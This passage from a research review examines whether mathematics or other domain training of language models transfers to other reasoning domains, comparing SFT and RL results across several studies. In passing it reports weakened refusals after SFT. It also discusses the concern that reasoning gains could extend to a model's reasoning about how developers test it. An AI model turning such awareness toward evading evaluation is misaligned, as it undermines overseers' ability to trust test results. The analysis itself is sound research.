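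The Berkeley group examined individual responses and found that some of the lower scores did not reflect worse reasoning. One ToolUse prompt asked for five facts about axolotls. The untrained Qwen model made the one correct request to a fact-finding program and stopped. After mathematics training, it made the same request but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, which the scorer marked as wrong. Another response did contain a reasoning error. Given a date in the 1840s for *Arthur's Magazine*, the trained model accepted the claim that *First for Women* started earlier, which the untrained model had rejected.

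The Berkeley group attribute the differences to how well the solution strategies that training favours match those each new task requires. They also trained a Qwen model on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems. It scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone, so the coding practice may have helped with mathematics. Adding the coding problems did not undo the losses in tool use or instruction following.

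SFT did more harm than RL in this study. After imitating 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B, the Qwen model got worse on ten of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Gemma got worse on all 14. Qwen may have fared better because it was imitating a model from its own family. Refusals weakened again. On WildGuardTest, which scores whether a model refuses when it should, Qwen's score fell from 74.0% to 24.5% after SFT and to 66.3% after RL. The SFT figure may exaggerate the change, because the test allowed only 4,096 tokens and the SFT models had learned to write much longer responses.

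### What holds across the studies

All three groups trained Qwen3-14B-Base with both methods, so their results can be compared. The table shows changes in percentage points from each group's own measurement of the base model. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given answer contains false information.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Science | Coding | Instructions | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
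| SFT, 1.5 passes (Huan and colleagues) | +39.0 | +13.3 | −7.8 | −26.9 | −33.4 |
| SFT, 1.5 passes (the Berkeley group) | +48.7 | +13.7 | −10.6 | −44.2 | −35.8 |
| SFT, 8 passes (Ren and colleagues) | +51.3 | +21.5 | +17.6 | +4.7 | +18.1 |
| RL (Huan and colleagues) | +42.7 | +15.1 | +10.9 | +0.8 | +5.0 |
| RL (the Berkeley group) | +18.8 | +4.9 | +5.9 | −6.6 | −6.7 |
| RL (Ren and colleagues) | +5.0 | +9.4 | +6.5 | +1.7 | +12.8 |

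Science improved in all six runs and coding in four, so transfer from mathematics to other reasoning is common for this model. The amount of transfer has little to do with how much mathematics the model learned. For example, the RL run by Ren and colleagues gained the least on the AIME but more in science than the Berkeley run.

Differences between laboratories account for some of the disagreement. The Berkeley group used nearly the same RL settings as Huan and colleagues and trained for longer, but reached 33.1% on AIME 2024, compared with Huan's 55.7%. The Berkeley group also measured the untrained model's planning score at 54.3%, compared with Huan's 10.7%. Recalculating the index for Huan's RL model with the 54.3% score lowers it from 84 to about 14, close to its value without the planning benchmark.

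The HaluEval results are probably also a measurement artifact. After SFT, the Qwen model scored 2.3% in one study and zero in another. The questions require a yes or no, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. A score near zero suggests the scorer found no usable answer, perhaps because the model wrote a long chain of thought where the test expected one word. In the remaining study, the score rose to 76.0% after one pass of SFT.

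The coding losses are harder to dismiss, because a dip and recovery during training doesn't account for the whole difference between the studies. The Berkeley SFT model's coding score was 10.6 points below its starting level after the model had processed about 60,000 solutions. Ren and colleagues' model was already 4.7 points above its starting level after about 20,000. Something besides the length of training must differ, such as the choice of problems or the way the test extracts a program from a long response.

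These losses still count against the claim that better reasoning in mathematics always improves performance elsewhere. In two independent experiments, a model made very large gains in competition mathematics but got worse at coding. The cause may be forgetting rather than worse reasoning. Longer training on good solutions removed the loss in the one study that tried it, which suggests that the model had not permanently lost the ability to code.

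A developer also can't predict from the choice between SFT and RL whether other abilities will improve or get worse. SFT on mathematics raised this model's coding score in one study and lowered it in two. RL raised its coding score in all three, but its instruction following got slightly better in two studies and worse in the other. RL also lowered Gemma's scores on most tests outside mathematics. None of the groups tried to hold any ability fixed or tested how well the models reasoned about themselves.

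## Transfer between six reasoning domains, and where it stops

Training a model only on mathematics shows how that training affects its performance in other domains, but not whether training on those domains would help with mathematics or with one another. To find out, Cheng and colleagues assembled Guru, a set of 92,000 training problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. They drew 3,000 problems at random from each domain, used RL to train a separate copy of the same base model on each sample, and tested every copy on all six domains.

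Logic here means large grid puzzles, puzzles about the order of up to 50 objects, and the ARC visual patterns. In simulation, the model predicts the output of a short program without running it, or works backwards from the output to the input. In one such problem, the output of an encryption program includes the number 901, and the model has to work out that the program multiplied 17 by 53. A typical table problem presents several financial tables and asks for the percentage change in research spending, which one table lists as $428 million in 2011 and $453 million in 2012. The answer is 5.84%.

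### How to read the matrix

The table shows gains, in percentage points, over Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. Each row is a copy of the model trained on one domain, and each column is a domain it was tested on. Gains in the trained domain are in bold.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **17.0** | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
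| Code | 5.9 | **9.3** | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | **3.7** | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | **25.4** | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | **8.0** | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | **23.2** |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Training on science raised the mathematics score by 16.5 points, almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on logic raised the logic score by 25.4 points, but no other single domain raised it by more than 4.4.

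Cheng and colleagues conclude that mathematics, code and science improve readily with training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tables need their own data. We can check this by dividing the average gain from the other five domains by the gain from a domain's own data. The result is 62% for mathematics and 45% for code, but only 19% for simulation, 18% for tables and 10% for logic. For science it is 170%, because training in every other domain raised the science score more than training in science did. This may be due to chance, since the science test had only 200 questions and the smallest of these differences was three questions.

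Code is a borderline case. Training on other domains raised the coding score by an average of 4.2 points and the table score by 4.3. Code looks as if it benefits more from other domains only because training on code raised the coding score much less than training on table problems raised the table score.

The copy trained on all 18,000 problems beat the specialist or came within two points of it in every domain. It had six times as much data as each specialist, but the domains evidently did not interfere with one another. A model with 32 billion parameters showed much the same pattern, except that its table score also improved modestly with training on other domains.

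### Familiarity, difficulty or answer format

Cheng and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to pretraining. The base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost anything can draw out abilities it already has in those domains. Its pretraining data included far fewer logic grids, so it has to learn how to solve them. Results with repeated attempts partly support this explanation. On AIME problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with a version trained on the full Guru set once both had 64 attempts per problem, which suggests that RL had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. But at 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

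Nobody measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained. In *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, an article from MBZUAI, one of the universities involved, Zhoujun Cheng says, "We assume that this is because math is heavily pretrained."

Logic and simulation may have gained little from training on other domains because their tests were hard, rather than because the subjects were unfamiliar. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains helped with the easier benchmarks but did much less for AIME problems and LiveCodeBench. It did almost nothing for ARC and the simulation problems, where the base model's scores were lowest.

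Answer format may also have contributed. The model puts its final answer in a box for mathematics, science and tables, but uses special tags for logic and a structured block of data for simulation. Training on mathematics could therefore teach a model how to present a science answer but not a logic answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because table answers also go in a box, yet mathematics training raised the table score by only 2.7 points.

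Answer format makes one of the paper's most striking comparisons hard to interpret. Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, which other developers had trained with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 but 0.5% on logic grids, where the Guru model of the same size scored 45.2%. Random guessing would fill in some of a grid correctly and earn partial credit, so a score of 0.5% suggests that the model rarely produced a grid the scorer could read.

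The matrix also depends on which version of each model Cheng and colleagues chose to report. They tested each copy every ten training steps and kept the version with the highest average over all 13 tests. This favours versions that happened to do well outside the trained domain and hides losses that appear later in training, so the absence of negative numbers in the matrix is weak evidence that RL does no harm. In a separate experiment, a model trained on harder mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, than one trained on a mixture of difficulties. It scored 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, an easy coding benchmark, where its accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps.

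The selection should inflate the gains from other domains, so it makes the low numbers for logic and simulation more convincing.

### Medicine, law and finance

Guru has no medical, legal or financial advice questions, which require a lot of background knowledge. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 openly available RL-trained models with their predecessors on 16 benchmarks, including several with knowledge-heavy questions like these. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-heavy questions.

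Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse in the domain they had trained on. Of the ten that improved there, four also improved in the other domains and six got worse in them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on code gained 30.1 points in coding and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while its 14-billion-parameter counterpart gained about 25 points in coding and 24 elsewhere. The developers used different data and settings, so the comparison can't show what caused these differences.

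Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at knowledge-heavy tasks. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy problems also got worse at knowledge-heavy tasks, but it improved at mathematics. They suggest that knowledge-heavy reasoning includes the structured reasoning used in mathematics and code, so skill transfers only from knowledge-heavy problems to structured ones.

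If training on a subject cannot raise a model's score on tests of that subject, then the fact that training on mathematics doesn't raise it either is weak evidence of a barrier between the subjects. Guru's logic results are better evidence, because training on logic raised the logic score a great deal. Some of the knowledge tests may also have failed to measure knowledge. A Llama model trained on finance went from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark with the possible answers yes, no and maybe, on which guessing would score far higher.

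Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points outside it. The first model had gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 outside it. They emphasize that the gap between the two numbers was about five points in both models and conclude that transfer was equally weak. For the non-separability claim, though, the size of the gap matters less than whether performance outside mathematics rose or fell, and it rose slightly in the Llama model but fell in the first.

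### Combinations that help and combinations that hurt

Developers usually train on several domains at once, and the effects of a combination can be hard to predict from its parts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and puzzles in every combination. The table shows the change in average score in each domain. (The code figure for all three domains is worked out from the overall average.)

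| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |
| Puzzles and code | +9.6 | +7.4 | +46.1 |
| Mathematics and code | +24.7 | +7.6 | +16.3 |
| All three | +27.3 | +6.2 | +40.7 |

Mathematics training lowered the coding score slightly and puzzle training raised it slightly, but training on both together lowered it by 22.6 points. Adding code to the mixture eliminated this drop.

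These results seem to contradict Guru, since both mathematics and code training raised the puzzle average by more than 13 points. Most of that gain came from logic grids, where code training raised the base model's score from 0.3% to 31.2%. But the version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developer had already trained to follow instructions scored 31.5% without further training. The base model was probably failing to give usable answers, and training on almost anything corrected this. When Li and colleagues started from the instruction-trained version, mathematics training raised the score on knights-and-knaves puzzles from 10.1% to around 25% but lowered the grid score to between 24.6% and 29.7%.

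The wording around a question can affect a model's score more than training does. Li and colleagues trained the base model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, then tested it on MBPP, a coding benchmark, using three templates (the standard wording that surrounds each question). It scored 3.0%, 51.8% and 64.4%. The base model had scored 64.8% before the puzzle training. A test with only one template could therefore suggest that the training had ruined the model's coding, damaged it, or left it almost unchanged. The choice of template could also partly explain the 22.6-point loss.

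### Chat training and mathematics training

If mathematics scores rise so easily, raising them may not require training on mathematics problems. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 competition mathematics problems and another on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts. The chat prompts have no correct answers, so a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses to them.

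| Benchmark | Before | After mathematics RL | After chat RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| MBPP (coding) | 44.1% | 61.1% | 56.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

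Mathematics training had a clear advantage only on the AIME and MBPP. In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, chat training scored higher on the AIME too, at 15.7% against 13.5% for mathematics training.

Yin and colleagues checked whether answer format explained the gains on MATH500. Chat training reduced format errors from 1.8% to 0.8% and reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0%, so most of the improvement came from better solutions. The coding results are less certain because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model probably failed to present its programs properly. It scored only 32.9% on HumanEval, far below the smaller model in the same family.

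The chat prompts cover many subjects, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognize correct reasoning. Chat training therefore includes some reasoning practice. Even so, training on 1,000 prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4%, which accounted for more than half of the eventual gain. This little training on such a different task seems more likely to draw out existing mathematical ability than to teach it.

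Yin and colleagues also describe an asymmetry, in which conversation needs its own prompts and its own kind of reward. The strength of this asymmetry depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, mathematics training achieved 45% of the gain from chat training, compared with 71% on Arena-Hard.

### Gains from random rewards

Gains from training with meaningless rewards are the hardest result to reconcile with transferred reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes 2025 experiments that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards went to correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

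*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also tried rewarding wrong answers. Both kinds of reward raised the base Qwen model's score, while a Llama model's score stayed the same or fell. The rewards did little for a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. The base model initially handled the test format badly, so part of its gain may come from an artificially low starting score.

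Researchers disagree about the rest. One explanation involves *clipping*, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of a word. Typically, an update stops reinforcing a word once its probability has risen by 20%. A word with a probability of 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06, but one at 0.9 never reaches it, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. As a result, random rewards can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

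Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination is unlikely to have affected its own experiments, because none of its training sets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That list may be incomplete, and it does not show whether the model had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that finds clipping too weak to produce the effect and points instead to the strength of the starting model, but it considers the question open.

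Models may not even need real problems to improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo model whose "questions" were strings of random tokens. One version put an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning before the random tokens, and the other used the tokens alone. The results of the two versions differed sharply, and a Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. According to the paper, the instruction can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

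A higher mathematics score after training on another domain therefore does not necessarily mean that the model learned a way of reasoning there that it then applied to mathematics. In Guru, science training raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 16.5 points, a smaller gain than a related model made when trained with random rewards. To show that something about science was responsible, researchers would need to train another copy of the model on the same questions with random rewards and find a clearly smaller gain. They should also test on problems newer than the base model and include models from other families.

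The random-reward results raise the same doubt about gains within mathematics. They cast less doubt on the logic results, because training on logic raised the logic score by 25.4 points, while training on five other domains barely raised it.

### Domains that stay flat without protection

None of these experiments repeats Guru's six-domain design. Yin and colleagues' results support Guru's finding that models improve at mathematics and code after training on many kinds of material. Support is mixed for the finding that models need logic data to improve at logic, since mathematics training helped Li and colleagues' instruction-trained model with one kind of puzzle but not another.

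If Guru's result is right, one kind of reasoning can improve a lot while another barely changes, even when no one tries to keep the second from changing. Mathematics training raised the mathematics score by 17.0 points and the simulation score by 1.5 points, about three questions out of 200. That is close to the zero change that Sahoo and colleagues' Proposition 2 allows.

They could reply that this training did not improve general inference. That may well be true, but the same reply would also apply to much of the RL that now raises mathematics scores, including the kind they cite as a reason for concern about situational awareness.

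However, a developer can't rely on this kind of separation, because which other domains improve depends not only on the training problems but also on what the base model already knows and how hard the other tasks are. The competing explanations for Guru's asymmetry also have different implications for a model's reasoning about itself. Models are trained on a lot of text about AI systems and how developers test them. If familiarity matters more, reasoning about such tests may improve as easily as mathematics did. If difficulty matters more, easy inferences may improve while long chains of reasoning about the model's own situation stay almost as weak as before.

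## Why shared methods transfer better than shared topics

Training in one domain can make a model worse in another, depending on how a training step changes weights that both domains use and which ways of solving problems the training rewards. Familiarity and difficulty do not explain this effect, though they may explain why logic and simulation barely improved in Guru.

### The effect of one small step

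A model's *loss* on a domain is a number that falls as its answers there improve. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on domain A moves the weights a little way against A's gradient, g_A. If the step size is η and domain B has the gradient g_B, the loss on B changes by about

−η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results.

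Suppose a model has only two weights, the step size is 0.1 and A's gradient is (2, 1). The step lowers the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The table shows how this step affects B for three possible values of B's gradient.

| B's gradient | Inner product | Change in B's loss | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | −0.1 | Better |
| (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | None |
| (−1, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 | +0.1 | Worse |

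Both domains use both weights in every row, yet B can improve, stay the same or get worse. Sharing a network makes transfer possible but doesn't determine whether it helps or hurts. This is another problem for Sahoo and colleagues' argument that an improvement stored in shared weights must apply to every subject.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used this rule to choose training data. They ran RL on six domains much like Guru's, training on one domain at each step and keeping a running average of the direction of each domain's gradient. Their method favoured domains from which the model was currently learning and whose gradients aligned with those of the other domains. Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than with other ways of choosing domains. Results got much worse when they ignored gradient alignment, so it seems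 to carry some information about transfer. However, the gradients of different domains aligned only weakly, and mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least.

The rule describes one small step, but a training run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. Under the rule, a step on A should also help B exactly as much as an equal step on B helps A, but measured transfer is often unequal. In Guru, simulation training helped mathematics far more than mathematics training helped simulation. *When Domains Interact* reports that effects between domains in RL are asymmetric and depend on the order of training.

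The rule also predicts almost no transfer from any domain to one so hard that the model never solves any of its problems. A tiny change to the model's weights will usually not earn any reward there, so the gradient is close to zero. This may partly explain why scores on Guru's hardest tests barely changed. Yet training on other domains can improve simulation in some models. When Yang and colleagues trained on tables alone, the simulation score rose by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 after mathematics training.

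Gradients can show that training on two domains moves the weights in the same direction, but not why. To predict transfer, a developer needs to know what the domains have in common.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley, whose RL runs on Qwen and Gemma appeared earlier, propose that domains are connected through strategies. In their mathematical model, a language model faced with problem x first picks a strategy z from a fixed list and then uses it to write an answer y:

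π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability of picking strategy z for problem x, and π(y | x, z) is the probability of then giving answer y. RL raises the probability of strategies that lead to right answers on the training problems. The effect on a new problem x′ depends on its *overlap* with each training problem, c, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are. If training makes a strategy four times as probable on one training problem, it multiplies the weight of that strategy on the new problem by 4^c. An overlap of 0.5 doubles the weight, an overlap of zero leaves it unchanged, and an overlap of −0.5 halves it. The model then rescales the weights so that the probabilities add up to 1.

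Their Theorem 4.1 describes where this process ends. For each strategy, add up the overlaps of all the training problems that the strategy can solve. S(x′) is the set of strategies with the highest total, which are the ones that training favoured. If π_0 is the base model and π_RL the trained one, then for every strategy in S(x′):

π_RL(z | x′) = π_0(z | x′) / π_0(S(x′) | x′)

The trained model uses only the strategies that training favoured, and their relative probabilities stay the same as in the base model.

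Suppose the base model picks enumeration (listing every possibility) with probability 0.5, algebra with probability 0.3 and case analysis with probability 0.2, and always succeeds when it picks a strategy that suits the problem. If training leaves only enumeration and algebra, in their original proportions, their probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375. The chance of solving a new problem that needs algebra then rises from 0.3 to 0.375, while the chance of solving one that needs case analysis falls from 0.2 to zero. Both problems could be about the same subject. Whether the model gains or loses depends on which strategy the problem needs, and the subject matters only insofar as it affects that.

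A similar theorem applies to SFT, which favours only the strategies that appear in the written solutions, whereas RL favours any strategy that works on the training problems. If algebra would have worked but every written solution used enumeration, the chance of success on the algebra problem would fall to zero under SFT instead of rising. The Berkeley group use this to explain why SFT did more damage than RL in their experiments. The theorem covers only the end of training, so it does little to explain the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues found during training.

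### What the theorem leaves out

The proof requires the model's internal representations to stay frozen, so training cannot change which problems the model treats as similar. It also requires that the training problems not overlap, which prevents practice on one from interfering with another. The Berkeley group note that linear independence, a weaker condition than no overlap, would be enough. Real training meets neither requirement exactly, because it adjusts the representations and uses thousands of related problems.

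The result also depends on a penalty for moving away from the base model, which in the theorem approaches zero but never reaches it. Many developers leave this penalty out, as Yang, Liu and colleagues did. Without it, the trained model keeps only the most probable of the strategies that work. In the example, if the model had the same preferences on the training problems, it would keep only enumeration, and its chance of success on the algebra problem would fall to zero.

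Even with the penalty, small differences in the training set can change the outcome completely. Suppose ten training problems overlap equally with the new one. If enumeration solves all ten and algebra solves nine, enumeration has the highest total, and algebra disappears in the limit of training. Real training stops long before that limit, so it would probably make algebra rarer rather than eliminate it.

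The theory's most important omission for the non-separability argument is improvement in skill. To predict accuracy from the choice of strategy, the theory assumes that training does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new problem. Sahoo and colleagues are worried about that kind of improvement, in which practice makes a model's inferences more reliable everywhere. The theorem shows how gains and losses can arise without such improvement, but it does not rule that improvement out.

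### Fewer strategies per question

The idea came from comparing solutions by the base Qwen model with those by the version trained on mathematics. The Berkeley group collected 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and coding. A language model described the strategy in each response, then grouped the responses by strategy with the source of each response hidden. A second language model checked the descriptions and the groups.

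The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. The decrease was largest in coding, even though all the training problems were mathematical. One coding problem was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 programs, eight used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two used the positions of the sorted values. After RL, all 16 programs used binary search.

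RL also introduced new strategies. Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) used one that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another coding question, all 16 base model responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained model responses used binary search.

The base model may already have used these strategies occasionally. A strategy that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Some of the 12.7% would probably have appeared in a second batch of 16 base responses, and comparing two such batches would show what share. A change from 0 to 11 out of 16 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but RL could have produced it by making a rare strategy common.

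The counts show that mathematics training changed the choice of strategy in another subject. The Berkeley group did not test the theorem's explanation for this change, because they did not measure overlaps and check whether they predicted which problems would gain or lose.

### Solving more problems or the same ones more often

If RL only shifts probability between existing strategies, it can still change how many problems a model solves given many attempts. The Berkeley group gave their models 1,024 attempts at each problem. The table shows the Qwen model's Pass@1 and Pass@1,024. BoxNet is a puzzle type from Reasoning Gym.

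| Benchmark | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (coding) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

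Accuracy on a single attempt rose on all six benchmarks, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved more problems on three and fewer on the other three. On BoxNet, Gemma's accuracy on one attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once rose from 16% to 30%.

The two measures can diverge because they are sensitive to different problems. Raising the chance of success on a problem from 20% to 60% greatly improves accuracy on one attempt, but makes no practical difference over 1,024 attempts, since the model would have solved the problem anyway. Making very rare successes a little more common barely changes accuracy on one attempt, but greatly improves the chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024.

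Several differences in the table are weak evidence. GPQA-Diamond questions have four answer options, so a model that guesses at random will almost certainly answer each one correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base model's perfect score therefore need not reflect any scientific ability. On the two AIME tests, the changes came from four problems, and three of those depended on one to three correct responses out of 1,024. A model with no successes in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of almost 0.3%.

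One coding problem gives much clearer evidence of a lost strategy. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which is fast if the program sorts the list first and too slow if it goes through the pairs one by one. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. A version trained on both mathematics and code never solved it, because every program it wrote ran out of time. Yet that version's accuracy on the whole coding benchmark had risen from 19.7% to 31.6%, so the gain from training did not extend to every problem even within coding.

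### Same method against same topic

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compares method and topic directly by varying one while holding the other fixed. It uses two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), and two solution methods.

*Invariant* reasoning means finding something that stays the same while everything else changes. If a gambler with £3 bets £1 at a time on fair coin tosses until she has either nothing or £10, her expected amount of money stays at £3, so her chance of reaching £10 is 3 in 10. *Double counting* means counting the same thing in two ways. If ten people each shake hands with three others, counting by person gives 30, which includes every handshake twice, so there were 15 handshakes.

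Each of the four combinations of topic and method had its own set of 500 problems. Goudarzi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of five base models on one set at a time, using 450 problems with written solutions, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then tested the copies on the other sets. For example, they compared how well copies solved probability problems with invariants after training on combinatorics with invariants (same method) or on probability with double counting (same topic).

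The table shows average accuracy over the four targets, followed by the advantage of same-method training in percentage points. The last column comes from a second experiment with different topics and methods. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Model | Before | After same-method training | After same-topic training | Advantage | Advantage, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.6% | 42.5% | 26.3% | 16.2 | 15.7 |
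| Llama-3-8B | 1.0% | 15.3% | 4.9% | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 2.0% | 19.3% | 9.1% | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7% | 13.2% | 4.1% | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.8% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 8.2 | 13.0 |

Same-method training won by an average of 10.8 points in the first experiment and 14.3 in the second. It did better in all 40 comparisons, which covered every model on every target.

Four of the five models started with scores near zero, so much of their improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. This affects the advantage of shared methods over shared topics much less, because both kinds of training taught the models to write out solutions and give final answers.

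Qwen, the only model that could already solve many of the problems, got worse after same-topic training. In the second experiment, the topics were number theory and geometry, and the methods were the complement method (count the cases you don't want and subtract them) and the pigeonhole principle (among 13 people, at least two were born in the same month). Training on geometry problems solved with complements lowered Qwen's accuracy on geometry problems solved with pigeonholes from 65.5% to 36.7%. Training on number theory problems solved with pigeonholes lowered it only to 61.8%. Training on a topic can therefore harm performance on that topic when the method changes.

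### How rotating the target removes differences in quality

Goudarzi and colleagues use each of the four sets as the target in turn. This avoids a problem with comparing only one same-method set and one same-topic set, where the same-method set might do better just because its solutions are better written.

Suppose training on combinatorics with invariants adds six points to a model's score on any target because the solutions in that set are especially clear. When the target is probability with invariants, the set shares the target's method, so the clearer solutions add six points to the advantage of same-method training over same-topic training. When the target is combinatorics with double counting, the set shares the target's topic, so they reduce that advantage by six points. The two effects cancel when the results for both targets are averaged. Differences in target difficulty also cancel,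 because models given either kind of training are evaluated on the same test.

In the second experiment, the advantage of same-method training averaged about 25 points on pigeonhole targets but only about 4 on complement targets. This could mean that the pigeonhole method transfers especially well, or that the pigeonhole sets were better training material for any target. The results are consistent with either explanation, but because of the rotation, the overall average advantage of 14.3 points does not depend on which is right.

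Rotation cannot remove a resemblance between a particular training set and a particular target. The researchers therefore measured the most obvious kind, similarity in the wording of the problems. On average, the problems in the same-topic sets were more similar to the targets, both in their words and in a numerical measure of meaning. If models were relying on familiar wording, same-topic training should have worked better.

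The results also held when the researchers changed the training. The runs in the table adjusted only a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the advantage averaged 11.1 points for the four models whose training worked (Mistral's did not). In single-seed runs, going from 150 to 450 training problems increased the advantage from 7.5 to 11.4 points. More same-topic problems brought almost no further improvement.

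### How far the result reaches

A language model wrote all the problems, and the researchers kept only those it solved with the intended method without being told which to use. This made the labels reliable, but it excluded problems that combine methods or can be solved by several, which are common in real mathematics. Problems within a set were also very similar, so "method" here may be closer to a standard recipe than to a broad way of reasoning.

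The size of the advantage depends on how far apart the topics and methods are. Probability and combinatorics are closely related, while invariants and double counting are quite different techniques, so the first experiment made it easy for method to matter more. The second is more convincing here because number theory and geometry have less in common. Neither experiment compares subjects as far apart as mathematics and medicine, where a model would also need different facts.

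All five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and learned by imitating solutions. The Berkeley theorem suggests that imitation ties a model more closely to the demonstrated method than RL does. Repeating the experiment with RL might therefore show a smaller advantage.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports supporting evidence from activity inside two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity in one task worked better on other tasks with the same type of reasoning than on tasks with a different type. The comparison covered 25 tasks, and none of 100,000 random reassignments of the types produced as large a difference. But this concerns what a classifier can detect in a model's activity, not what the model learns from training. The tasks grouped under arithmetic also share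 a subject, so the comparison doesn't fully separate reasoning type from topic.

### Breaking reasoning into component skills

A method such as double counting is itself made of smaller skills. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, built a benchmark to test five of them separately in mathematics, science, coding and tasks that need little reasoning:

- *calculation*, such as finding the second-largest prime factor of 49,766 (149)
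- *enumeration*, such as counting the ways to distribute letters among boxes
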